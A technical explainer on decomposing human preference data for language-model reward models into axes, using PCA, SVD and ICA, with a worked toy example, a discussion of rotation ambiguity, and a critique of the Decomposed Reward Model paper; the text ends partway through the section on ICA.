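# Matrix decompositions of preference data: which ones give reward axes that people can audit and steer

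## How preference judgments become a matrix, and why its axes are not unique

Matrix decomposition of preference data is a family of methods for breaking down what people like in the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots. The data consist of many choices in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train the model to produce more answers of the kind people pick, and in the process they usually reduce the choices to one score per answer. A decomposition splits that score into several parts, called reward axes, such as brevity, warmth or caution. Answers differ along these axes, and different people can value them differently.

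If an axis tracks brevity, an outsider can audit it by checking what it rewards, and a developer can steer with it by changing its weight to get shorter or longer answers. But a decomposition returns axes from any table of numbers, even a random one, and infinitely many sets of axes usually fit the same table equally well. Most of the work is finding out which axes measure a property that people can name.

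### From choices to a reward

The people who do the judging are annotators, and the program trained on their choices is a reward model. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

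P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse turns a probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Since the formula uses only differences between rewards, adding 10 to every reward does not change the predicted preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) states formally that, under Bradley-Terry, the data determine the reward only up to an additive constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that two rewards are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the items they score.

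Standard practice also discards the record of which annotator made each choice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers merge annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule, then fit one reward model to the result. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question where 51% of people prefer the first answer and 49% the second. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of its users unhappy. Any method for recovering differences between people therefore has to use the individual choices before they are merged.

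### Three annotators and three pairs

In a toy example, annotators A, B and C each judge three pairs of responses. The first response is shorter than the second in pair 1, warmer in pair 2, and both shorter and warmer in pair 3. The responses in each pair are otherwise equivalent. A values brevity, B values warmth and C values both. Each cell below holds the log-odds that the annotator prefers the first response, with the probability in brackets.

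| | Pair 1 (shorter) | Pair 2 (warmer) | Pair 3 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| B | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| C | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of picking either response. Someone who disliked brevity would have −2 in the first column, which means a 12% chance of picking the shorter response.

This table is the matrix M. Its third column is the sum of the first two, and C's row is the sum of A's and B's, so two axes are enough to rebuild all nine numbers. The brevity axis has loadings (2, 0, 2), so it affects pairs 1 and 3 but not pair 2. The warmth axis has loadings (0, 2, 2). The annotators' weights on brevity and warmth are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. If the rows of the matrix W are these weights and the rows of the matrix H are the loadings, then M = WH. The number of axes, here two, is the rank of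 the factorization.

The additions work in log-odds but not in percentages. C's preference in pair 3 is 2 + 2 = 4 in log-odds, but the corresponding probabilities are 88%, 88% and 98%, and the first two do not sum to the third. The table of all nine probabilities has rank three, so factoring it exactly requires a third axis, which matches no quality that the people in the example care about.

### Three tables to factor

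M is an idealised version of the annotator-by-judgment matrix, which has one row per annotator and one column per compared pair. A real one holds zeros and ones, because annotators report their choices but not their log-odds. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) treat each entry as a biased coin toss whose log-odds are the product of annotator weights and loadings, which is the toy example with noise added. This matrix shows most directly which annotators agree, and on which pairs. It can't be used to predict preferences about responses that no annotator has seen unless its columns are linked to the text. Their method, PReF, makes that link with a neural network that predicts the loadings from the prompt and the responses.

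A second approach builds the matrix from the responses rather than the annotators. A language model represents text internally as a long list of numbers called an embedding. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 compared pairs and subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. This gives a matrix with one row per pair and one column per embedding dimension, with 2,048 columns for a small model and 4,096 for a larger one. A reward is a direction in the embedding space, and a response pair agrees with the reward if its embedding difference points the same way.

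Such a table is easy to build from almost any preference dataset, and its axes can be applied directly to new text. It records how chosen responses tend to differ from rejected ones, but not who chose them. In the toy example, it would contain some "shorter" differences and some "warmer" ones, but nothing to show that A cares only about brevity. A large spread along some direction also does not prove that anyone values it, because responses may simply vary a lot in that respect.

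The remaining option is to fit a reward direction to each annotator separately and factor those directions together. Barreto and colleagues learn shared features of responses and a weight vector for each annotator, stack the vectors into a matrix, and read each dimension as a criterion that people use. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues take a similar approach in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), splitting each annotator's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The resulting axes describe differences in what people value and can be applied to new responses. However, each row is itself an estimate in a space with thousands of dimensions, often based on only a couple of dozen choices.

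Features learned without knowing who made each choice can summarise the average well but miss what divides people. Barreto and colleagues compared models on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. One model learned its features from the pooled choices, then fitted weights to a new person using ten of that person's choices. It predicted the new person's preferences no better than a model that made no adjustment. A model that knew during training who made each choice reached about 70% accuracy, though the simulated people were evenly divided in their tastes, which favours this model.

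### Gaps in the matrix

Real annotator-by-judgment matrices are nearly empty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three open preference datasets, including its own, Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Median comparisons per annotator | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | unknown | 1 |
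| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last column matters most. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM, which gathers opinions from people in many countries, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two annotators judge the same item. Suppose the toy example had been collected that way, with A judging only pair 1, B only pair 2 and C only pair 3. The remaining entries would be 2, 2 and 4. A single axis with loadings (2, 2, 4) and a weight of 1 for every annotator reproduces them perfectly, but so does the true account with two axes and three different people. The data give no reason to prefer either account and no longer show that the annotators disagree.

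Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem "ill-posed" on most available datasets because the datasets lack overlap. They could use PRISM only after adding 50 artificial judgments by language models to each prompt.

Methods that work through embeddings need less exact overlap, since two different pairs can differ in the same quality, but overlap still matters. When Eldagla and colleagues built an artificial population to test their method, they had every simulated person judge the same pool of responses. If each person had instead received responses written for them alone, one shared direction could have separated chosen from rejected responses according to whom they were written for, and the test would not have measured personal taste. Shared items also put annotators on a common scale. Only the product of an annotator's weight and a reward difference affects the choice, so doubling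 the weight and halving the difference changes nothing observable. The proof in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses comparisons that several experts have labelled to rule out this rescaling.

The pattern of missing entries also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) models a matrix of users and items with a few hidden features, and assumes that each user compares randomly chosen pairs. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves, so the missing entries reflect their interests. For example, someone who asks about religion will have different entries missing from someone who asks about spreadsheets.

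The entries that do exist are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect the same consistency from someone who has an 80% chance of choosing one particular side in each comparison. Different people agree less often. In the MultiPref dataset, two screened experts rate each item, and Jha found that they gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

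A single choice therefore gives very little information about the log-odds behind it. If a person picks the first response W times in d repeats, the plain estimate of the log-odds is log(W / (d − W)) (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Seven picks out of eight give 1.95, close to the 2 in the toy example, but one pick out of one gives infinity. Repeats are rare in practice. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public chatbot comparison site, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

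Adding more people cannot make up for the lack of repeated judgments from each person, because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging log-odds. Suppose three people have log-odds of −1.5, −1.5 and 4 of choosing the first response in a pair. Their average log-odds is 0.33, which favours the first response, but their average probability of choosing it is only 45%. Polling more such people, with one vote each, would therefore still favour the second response. A factorization gets around this only by assuming that a few axes explain all the cells, which lets it use the data in some cells to estimate others.

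Without annotator identities, even that isn't possible. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a pair of responses on which anonymous votes split 50–50. Everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may see a tie but be forced to pick. All three situations produce identical data. Asking the same people twice distinguishes the firm split from the other two, because only people with firm preferences consistently repeat their answers. Letting people abstain reveals the ties. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably recover from anonymous labels how much reward differences vary between people.

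A decomposition can also only recover an axis if the responses vary along it, no matter how many annotations are collected. If none of the pairs in the toy example differed in warmth, B would look like a person without preferences. Zhang and colleagues found something like this at scale. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who disagreed widely over traditional versus secular values and over security versus self-expression. The 21 language models they tested wrote almost entirely secular, self-expressive answers in English. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained no traditional one, or none that stressed security. Standard training methods then failed to learn preferences about these values. When the researchers prompted a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, models fine-tuned on the new pairs beat the original model on the intended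 value about 70 to 90% of the time, up from roughly chance.

### Why the axes are not unique

Now suppose the matrix is complete and free of noise. The axes are still not settled. Take any invertible matrix R, with as many rows and columns as there are axes, and insert it together with its inverse between the two factors:

M = WH = (WR)(R⁻¹H)

WR is a new table of annotator weights and R⁻¹H is a new table of loadings, but their product is still M. This is called the rotation ambiguity, although R can also stretch and shear the axes. Here are the toy example's original axes and two alternatives, given by R = [1 1; 1 −1] and R = [1 1; 0 1] (a semicolon starts a new row).

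| First axis | Second axis | A's weights | B's weights | C's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) brevity | (0, 2, 2) warmth | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) both qualities together | (1, −1, 0) brevity against warmth | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| (2, −2, 0) brevity minus warmth | (0, 2, 2) warmth | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

Each line rebuilds all nine log-odds exactly, but the three lines describe different groups of people. On the first, A and B care about unrelated things. On the second, they are opponents on a single question about which C has no view. The third is the most misleading, because its warmth axis has the same loadings as the original one, but A, who is indifferent to warmth, has a weight of 1 on it. That weight cancels the "minus warmth" in the first axis. An annotator's weight on one axis depends on what the other axes are, so even an axis with the correct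 loadings can mislead readers about who values it.

The number of free entries in R grows quickly, from four with two axes to 64 with eight, and only eight of those 64 amount to rescaling the axes. R cannot change the model's predictions or the space that the axes jointly span. The three lines would therefore have identical held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of the fitting that the model predicts correctly, on any test set, so this measure cannot help us choose between them.

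Eldagla and colleagues write that, in their own method, numbers computed from a single raw column of an unconstrained fit "carry no meaning". A suitable R could give almost any value to the column's alignment with a known direction, such as one for politeness, without changing any prediction. They instead report each person's complete reward direction, which is the same under every R. An auditor who takes one axis from an unconstrained fit and names it after reading its ten highest-scoring responses learns nothing about the annotators, because another run of the same program could have produced a different axis and led to a different name.

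Adding a penalty on large numbers is common, but it doesn't make the axes unique. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the length of each person's weight vector, which controls the scale and makes training more stable. But rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the penalty is the same for a set of weights and any pure rotation of it.

### Four assumptions that narrow the choice

Axes are identifiable if the data determine them up to order and scale. To get identifiable axes, a method must make an assumption that rules out most choices of R. Current methods use four such assumptions, alone or in combination.

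- Orthogonality puts the axes at right angles, which amounts to assuming that the qualities people respond to vary without any correlation between them.
- Independence is stricter. It supposes that knowing where a response stands on one axis gives no information of any kind about where it stands on another.
- Sparsity supposes that any given response differs from its rival in only a few qualities, or that any given person cares about only a few.
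- Non-negativity supposes that qualities only ever add to a response's appeal, so that no axis subtracts from what another has contributed.

These are claims about people and responses. They can be false, and they conflict with each other. In the toy example, the brevity and warmth axes are not orthogonal, because pair 3 loads on both. The axes on the second line of the table are orthogonal, so a method that requires orthogonality will select "both qualities together" and "brevity against warmth". A method that requires non-negative numbers rules out those axes because they include negative numbers, but it allows the brevity and warmth axes. Each method correctly returns axes that satisfy its constraints, but whether those axes match anything in how annotators think requires separate evidence.

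### Three tests for an axis

An axis is meaningful if people can say what it rewards. To find out, researchers commonly collect the responses that score highest and lowest on the axis and ask for a label. Shenfeld and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 for this and got labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", that closely resembled the traits they had built into their artificial data. People can also rate interpretability. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of components from inside a language model on a scale from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen sparse features averaged 52.8.

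However, people label axes easily and find patterns even in mixtures. The crowdworkers often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Labels that rely on example texts written by a language model can also depend on which model wrote the texts. When Eldagla and colleagues had two models write texts to define "repetition", the resulting directions pointed partly in opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct. Vague or mistaken labels quickly fail a harder version of the test, in which someone new uses the label to predict which of two unseen responses scores higher on the axis.

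**Stability** is whether refitting the model gives the same axes. To measure it, one refits the model from a different random start, then on different pairs or different annotators. One then matches the axes of the two fits, since their order and signs may have changed, and computes the cosine of the angle between each axis and its match. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Refitting the old data from a new start tests whether the method consistently gives one set of axes, which an unconstrained fit generally won't. Refitting on new data tests whether an axis belongs to the population or only to the sample. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.3 is far above chance but still far from the same axis.

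An axis can be used for steering if changing its weight changes behaviour in the intended way. The simplest experiment is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them under the new weights, and the top scorer becomes the answer. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses per prompt and counted how often a simulated user preferred the result to the choice of an ordinary reward model. This win rate measures how well a whole set of weights suits a person. To test a single axis, one has to change its weight alone and measure both the quality it should control and the qualities it should leave unchanged. Side effects can be large. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods of fitting reward models to individuals and found declines of up to 20% on benchmarks of safety and reasoning, which the methods were not meant to affect.

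## Orthogonal axes from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) behind it resolve the rotation ambiguity with two rules. The axes must be at right angles, and the first must reproduce as much of the table as a single axis can, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Unless two axes tie in how much they reproduce, everyone who factors the same table gets the same axes. Those axes may still not match anybody's tastes, as in the toy example.

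### SVD on the toy example

SVD rebuilds a table as a sum of layers. Each layer is a column of annotator weights multiplied by a row of loadings, and a number called the singular value measures the layer's size.

1. Multiply the transpose of M by M. The result, MᵀM, records how strongly the answers to any two pairs of responses go together.
2. Find the directions that MᵀM stretches without turning, called eigenvectors. These are the axes.
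3. Take the square root of each stretching factor, or eigenvalue. These are the singular values, and they put the axes in order, largest first.
4. Scale each axis to length one and multiply M by it to get the annotators' weights.

For the three annotators and three pairs,

MᵀM = [8 4 12; 4 8 12; 12 12 24]

This matrix multiplies (1, 1, 2) by 36, (1, −1, 0) by 4, and the remaining perpendicular direction, (1, 1, −1), by 0, so two axes are enough. The singular values are √36 = 6 and √4 = 2. Each cell below is the sum of its values in the first and second layers.

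| | Pair 1 (shorter) | Pair 2 (warmer) | Pair 3 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| B | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| C | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The first axis is "brevity plus warmth" and the second is "brevity against warmth". SVD could not return the two tastes behind the data because it requires loadings at right angles, and the tastes' loadings are not, since they overlap in pair 3. It also requires the annotators' weights on different axes to be at right angles, but the weights for the two tastes are 60 degrees apart because annotator C has both.

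The method can succeed on easier data. If we remove C and pair 3 and raise A's taste for brevity from 2 to 3, the remaining table has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and SVD returns brevity and warmth exactly.

Principal component analysis often produces one overall axis followed by a contrast. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) use nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variation and has the same sign on all nine measurements, so they interpret it as overall size. The second explains 16.7% and contrasts a tooth's length with its height and width, which they interpret as shape. In preference data, if most people like most of the qualities in question, we should expect the first axis to capture general appeal and later axes to capture trade-offs, even if no annotator thinks in trade-offs.

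The ordering is useful because keeping only the first few layers gives the closest possible table of that rank, measured by squared error. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the total variation as a common but subjective cut-off for how many components to keep. In the toy example, the squares of the nine log-odds sum to 40 and the first layer accounts for 36, or 90%, so an analyst using the 70% cut-off would keep only that layer. But A and B have identical rows in the first layer, (1, 1, 2), so this summary would erase their entire disagreement.

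### Centring and signs

PCA in the strict sense subtracts each column's average before running SVD. In a table of annotators, that removes the average annotator, whose log-odds in the toy example are (4/3, 4/3, 8/3). These are proportional to the first axis, (1, 1, 2), so that axis only described the average. Centring leaves the differences between each person and the average. The two singular values are then both 2, so any two perpendicular axes in the same plane are equally good. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that some fields use "SVD" to mean only the version without centring, so a paper's label for its method does not always show whether the data were centred.

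The signs are also arbitrary. Multiplying both an axis's loadings and its annotator weights by −1 leaves the layer unchanged, so "brevity against warmth" could equally be "warmth against brevity". In a reward, the sign determines whether short answers gain or lose points. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008) warn in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* that the ambiguity can significantly affect the conclusions people draw, and they propose a way to choose the sign.

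### Decomposed Reward Models

The best-known use of PCA on preference data for language models is the Decomposed Reward Model of Luo and colleagues. An ordinary reward model scores a response by multiplying the response's embedding by a single vector, called the reward head. Luo and colleagues replace the single head with many heads, which they get without any training.

They start from their 550,000 embedding differences, chosen minus rejected. People labelled some of the pairs and GPT models labelled others. PCA on the differences gives one component per embedding dimension, and each component serves as a reward head. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, they keep both the component and its negative. The main experiments use the 50 components with the largest variance and their negatives, for a total of 100 heads.

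To adapt to a new user, they take a few of that user's choices and weight each head by how well it predicts them:

kᵢ ∝ exp(average of log σ(wᵢ · z))

Here wᵢ is the head and z is the embedding difference for one of the user's choices. The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the probabilities the head assigns to what the user chose. A head that gives every choice a probability of 50% gets 0.5, one that confidently predicts every choice gets nearly 1, and one that is confidently wrong gets nearly 0. If a component is irrelevant to the user, its positive and negative heads get similar weights and cancel out.

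Five examples can be enough because the formula only has to weight a fixed list of heads. However, it cannot give any head more than twice the weight of an indifferent one, so the user's reward is always a blend of many heads, and nobody can read it from a single axis.

Luo and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) covers more personal criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. They treated each category as a user. They set the weights with 15 labelled pairs per category on RewardBench and five on RPR, and repeated the sampling of pairs 20 times. One baseline was a single head trained on the same 550,000 pairs. Another was a set of 100 random heads, weighted with the same formula and examples. The table shows average accuracy. Where they tried two kinds of random heads, it shows the better set.

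| Benchmark | Source of embeddings | Single trained head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR | Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RPR | Gemma-2-9B chat model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B reward model | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench | Llama3-8B reward model | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
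| RewardBench | Gemma-2-9B chat model | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

The PCA heads scored highest in every row. The random heads are a fairer comparison than the single head, because they too were given examples from the category being tested, and the single head was not. In the first row, the PCA heads scored 18.6 points higher than the single head. Random heads with five examples achieved 13.4 points of that gain, so most of it came from having many heads and some examples to weight them with. PCA added the other 5.2 points.

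The best evidence for PCA itself comes from the chat model, which was not trained as a reward model. On RPR, its PCA heads scored higher than the trained head, while its random heads scored much lower. Luo and colleagues write that PCA improved on the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those figures match the gains over the random heads. Their reported scores give gains over the trained head of 9.4% and 6.7%.

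With the Llama3-8B model on RewardBench, the PCA heads' whole gain over the single head came from a set of difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 75.5%. They were slightly behind in the other three categories. Performance on RewardBench levelled off at around 15 examples and 100 heads. With only three examples, results were unstable and fewer heads sometimes did better, probably because so few examples often put weight on the wrong heads.

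### What the individual heads measure

Luo and colleagues also scored each of the top 100 heads on its own and reported the best one for each category. With the Gemma-2B model, head 9 was right on 96.4% of the humour pairs, against 69.0% for the trained head, and on 79.8% of the user-friendliness pairs, against 50.6%. Head 12 was the best for storytelling, at 82.5%, and for linguistic creativity, at 88.5%. They conclude that the heads are interpretable and correspond to particular preferences.

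They chose each winner on the same data that they used to report its score, which inflates the score. The smallest RPR categories they used have a little over 80 pairs. If 100 heads guessed at random on 84 pairs, the best of them would be expected to get about 64% right. Head 9 scored far higher on humour, at 96.4%, so it does track something in those pairs. The selection matters more for narrow leads, such as head 12's 88.5% on linguistic creativity against the trained head's 81.7%. On safety, even the best of the 100 heads scored 74.5%, below the trained head's 75.9%.

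An auditor also can't tell what a head rewards from a high score on one category. Head 9 was best at both humour and user-friendliness, so it may track informality, short sentences, or something else that the preferred responses in both categories share. To find out, someone would have to label the head and test the label on new pairs. Luo and colleagues write that they did not examine each head to identify its attribute, and they leave open whether the last 100 heads capture anything besides noise. They also warn that the method does not control what a head means, so a head could learn a harmful preference without anyone noticing.

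Other results in the paper suggest that many heads are mixtures. Weights fitted to the safety category were spread fairly evenly over the heads, so there was no single safety axis to inspect. The first head was the most accurate overall with both reward models. With Llama3-8B, it was also the best head for ordinary chat, safety, reasoning and scientific rigour. It looks like an axis of general quality, similar to "brevity plus warmth" in the toy example or overall size in the fossil teeth.

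### Does preference learning lead to PCA?

Luo and colleagues justify the method with a derivation meant to link reward modelling to PCA, but a sign error undermines the derivation.

They look for the reward head w that maximises

J(w) = average of log σ(w · z) − λ‖w‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, and the second, with λ > 0, penalises long vectors. They assume that the differences z average to zero, which they say normalisation can ensure. At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

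average of (1 − σ(w · z)) z = 2λw

For small x, they then replace 1 − σ(x) with ½ + cx, without giving the value of the constant c. The ½ drops out because z averages to zero. Writing Σ for the average of zzᵀ, they get cΣw = 2λw, which would make w an eigenvector of Σ and therefore a principal component.

The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ − x/4 and c = −¼. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw, and a nonzero solution requires Σ to have a negative eigenvalue. Σ has none, because wᵀΣw is an average of the squares (w · z)², so the only solution is w = 0.

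The exact answer is also w = 0, so the approximation is not the cause. J has a single peak, and its exact gradient at w = 0 is half the average of z, which the derivation assumes to be zero. If people tend to choose shorter responses, the evidence is that chosen responses are shorter on average than rejected ones. Centring subtracts the average difference, which makes chosen and rejected responses equal on average in every quality, so the best linear reward gives every response the same score.

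Suppose we keep the average difference and call it μ. The same approximation then gives

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix. Along each principal component, the weight is 2μᵢ / (sᵢ + 8λ), where μᵢ is the average difference in that direction and sᵢ is the average squared difference. A trained reward therefore follows what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, and it discounts directions in which the pairs vary a lot. PCA ranks those directions first.

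Luo and colleagues also state the problem with w fixed at length one and no penalty. Eigenvectors solve the approximate version of that problem. When the differences are centred, the best eigenvector is the one with the smallest variance, which PCA ranks last. Luo and colleagues call the relationship approximate and say that it does not make preference learning equivalent to PCA.

### The preference labels

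PCA without centring also has the problem that its axes don't depend on which response in each pair was chosen. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ is the same as zzᵀ. The axes would therefore be identical if every annotator had made the opposite choice, or if a coin toss had decided each one. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of each difference at random before running PCA, and lists this method among unsupervised techniques.

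Luo and colleagues ran PCA with scikit-learn's default settings, which centre the data first, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's *PCA*. Centring subtracts μμᵀ from Σ, which removes variation along the average preference. The labels affect the axes only through this step. Reversing every choice still leaves the axes unchanged, since (−μ)(−μ)ᵀ equals μμᵀ.

In an extreme case, PCA can discard the only quality annotators care about. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 10 units of formatting and 1 unit of brevity. Annotators always choose the shorter response and don't care about formatting, so they choose the more heavily formatted one half the time. If formatting and brevity vary independently, the embedding differences (chosen minus rejected) are (10, 1) and (−10, 1) in equal numbers. PCA without centring ranks formatting first, with an average square of 100, and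 brevity last, with 1. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves brevity with no variance, whereas a trained reward head would put all its weight on brevity.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports the same weakness in work on steering vectors, which are directions researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. If all pairs differ by the same vector, averaging the differences recovers that vector. The first principal component instead gives the direction in which the differences vary most.

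None of this changes the accuracy figures, which were measured and don't depend on the derivation. The labels enter through the user's five or 15 examples and through the earlier training of the two reward models that supplied most of the embeddings. PCA probably helps by reducing 2,048 dimensions to the 50 directions along which responses differ most. Five choices are too few to determine a direction in the full space, but they can give a rough idea of which of the 50 a user leans towards.

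One could test this explanation by shuffling the chosen and rejected labels, running PCA again, and repeating the adaptation with the users' real choices. If accuracy did not drop, the axes would describe how responses vary, and preferences would enter only through the weights. Luo and colleagues compared their heads with trained and random ones, but those comparisons don't settle the question.

### Later work

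Researchers have since extended the method more than they have tested its foundations. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) repeats the account and describes the heads as interpretable components. The most informative follow-up is a robotics paper, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). In it, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues point out that the original work measured how accurately the rewards predict choices but did not train anything on them. They applied PCA to preferences over the movements of simulated cars and robots, then trained controllers on the resulting personal rewards.

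One of their tests uses a simulated kitchen with three users, who want a robot to open the microwave, move the kettle or flip the light switch. They ran two versions of the method. The anonymous version had no information about which user made each choice, while the other used that information to learn the embeddings before applying PCA.

| User wants | Accuracy, anonymous | Task success, anonymous | Accuracy, with identities | Task success, with identities |
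|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave opened | 84.4% | 70.2% | 84.4% | 52.8% |
| Kettle moved | 79.6% | 2.8% | 82.7% | 90.0% |
| Light switched on | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 97.0% |

For the light switch, the two rewards predicted held-out choices about equally well, but a robot trained on one never completed the task and a robot trained on the other almost always did. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward can steer behaviour. The kitchen is an easier setting than human preferences about text. Each simulated user wants exactly one thing, and Kalra and colleagues set the number of components to the number of tasks, a number nobody knows in advance for real annotators.

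In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that an autoencoder worked better than PCA for compressing image attributes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. They wanted to predict which of two generated images a particular person would prefer. A vision model marked 50,000 images for the presence of about 512 named attributes, such as art styles and moods, and the autoencoder compressed these into 50 dimensions. Weights fitted to each person's past choices predicted about 77% of held-out choices. Bai and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's advantage over PCA to interactions between attributes that a linear method misses. Their result does not bear directly on PCA of embedding differences, because they compressed a table of image attributes. They also state that the 50 dimensions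 describe images and that preferences enter only through each person's weights.

### When right angles are good enough

The toy example shows why perpendicular axes can predict well and still mislead. Suppose a new annotator, D, has log-odds of 2 on pair 1 and −2 on pair 2, and we want to predict pair 3. D's weights are 0 and 2 on the SVD axes (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), and 1 and −1 on the original brevity and warmth axes. Both give 0 for pair 3, because both sets of axes span the same plane and two answers are enough to locate D in it. Only the plane matters for compressing a large table or fitting a reward to a new person from a few examples, and PCA finds it with little computation and no random start.

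Reading the axes is riskier, because an auditor who saw "brevity against warmth" would wrongly take A and B for opponents. The same thing happens whenever tastes are correlated. If many people who like caution also like detail, PCA tends to merge the two into one axis and then add a second that sets them against each other. An auditor can avoid this problem by looking at a person's complete reward direction. A's is (2, 0, 2) on any set of axes, which shows a taste for brevity.

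A developer would have similar trouble steering. Turning up "brevity against warmth" to get shorter answers would also make them colder. To change brevity alone, the developer has to raise both axes together, since (1, 1, 2) + (1, −1, 0) = (2, 0, 2). Finding that combination requires an independent measure of brevity, which the developer could use directly instead.

Compression can also misrepresent a small group with an unusual taste. If 95 annotators are like C, who values both qualities, and five are like A, who values only brevity, the second SVD axis accounts for just 0.4% of the table's sum of squares, and almost any cut-off rule would drop it. The remaining one-axis summary would predict that those five people choose the warmer response in pair 2 about 73% of the time, although they have no preference between the two responses.

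## Independent components and rotated principal components

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that how much an annotator values one axis gives no information about how much they value another. It does not require loadings at right angles, the requirement that made PCA miss brevity and warmth in the toy example. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as a search for the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between components. PCA can impose independence only up to second order, so it removes correlations but not other kinds of dependence.

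### Centre, whiten, rotate

Suppose a fourth annotator, who values neither brevity nor warmth, joins A, B and C, and each of the four represents a quarter of a large population. Half of the people who value brevity also value warmth, and so do half of the people who don't value brevity, so the two tastes are independent. ICA then takes three steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average annotator.
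2. Whiten the data: run PCA and divide the weights on each component by their standard deviation. Every component then has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others.
3. Rotate the whitened axes together until the weights on them are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve.

In step 2, PCA again returns "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity against warmth". The table shows each person's whitened weights on those two axes, next to their actual tastes on the same scale. A taste of −1 means the person values the quality less than average.

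| Annotator | Brevity plus warmth | Brevity against warmth | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

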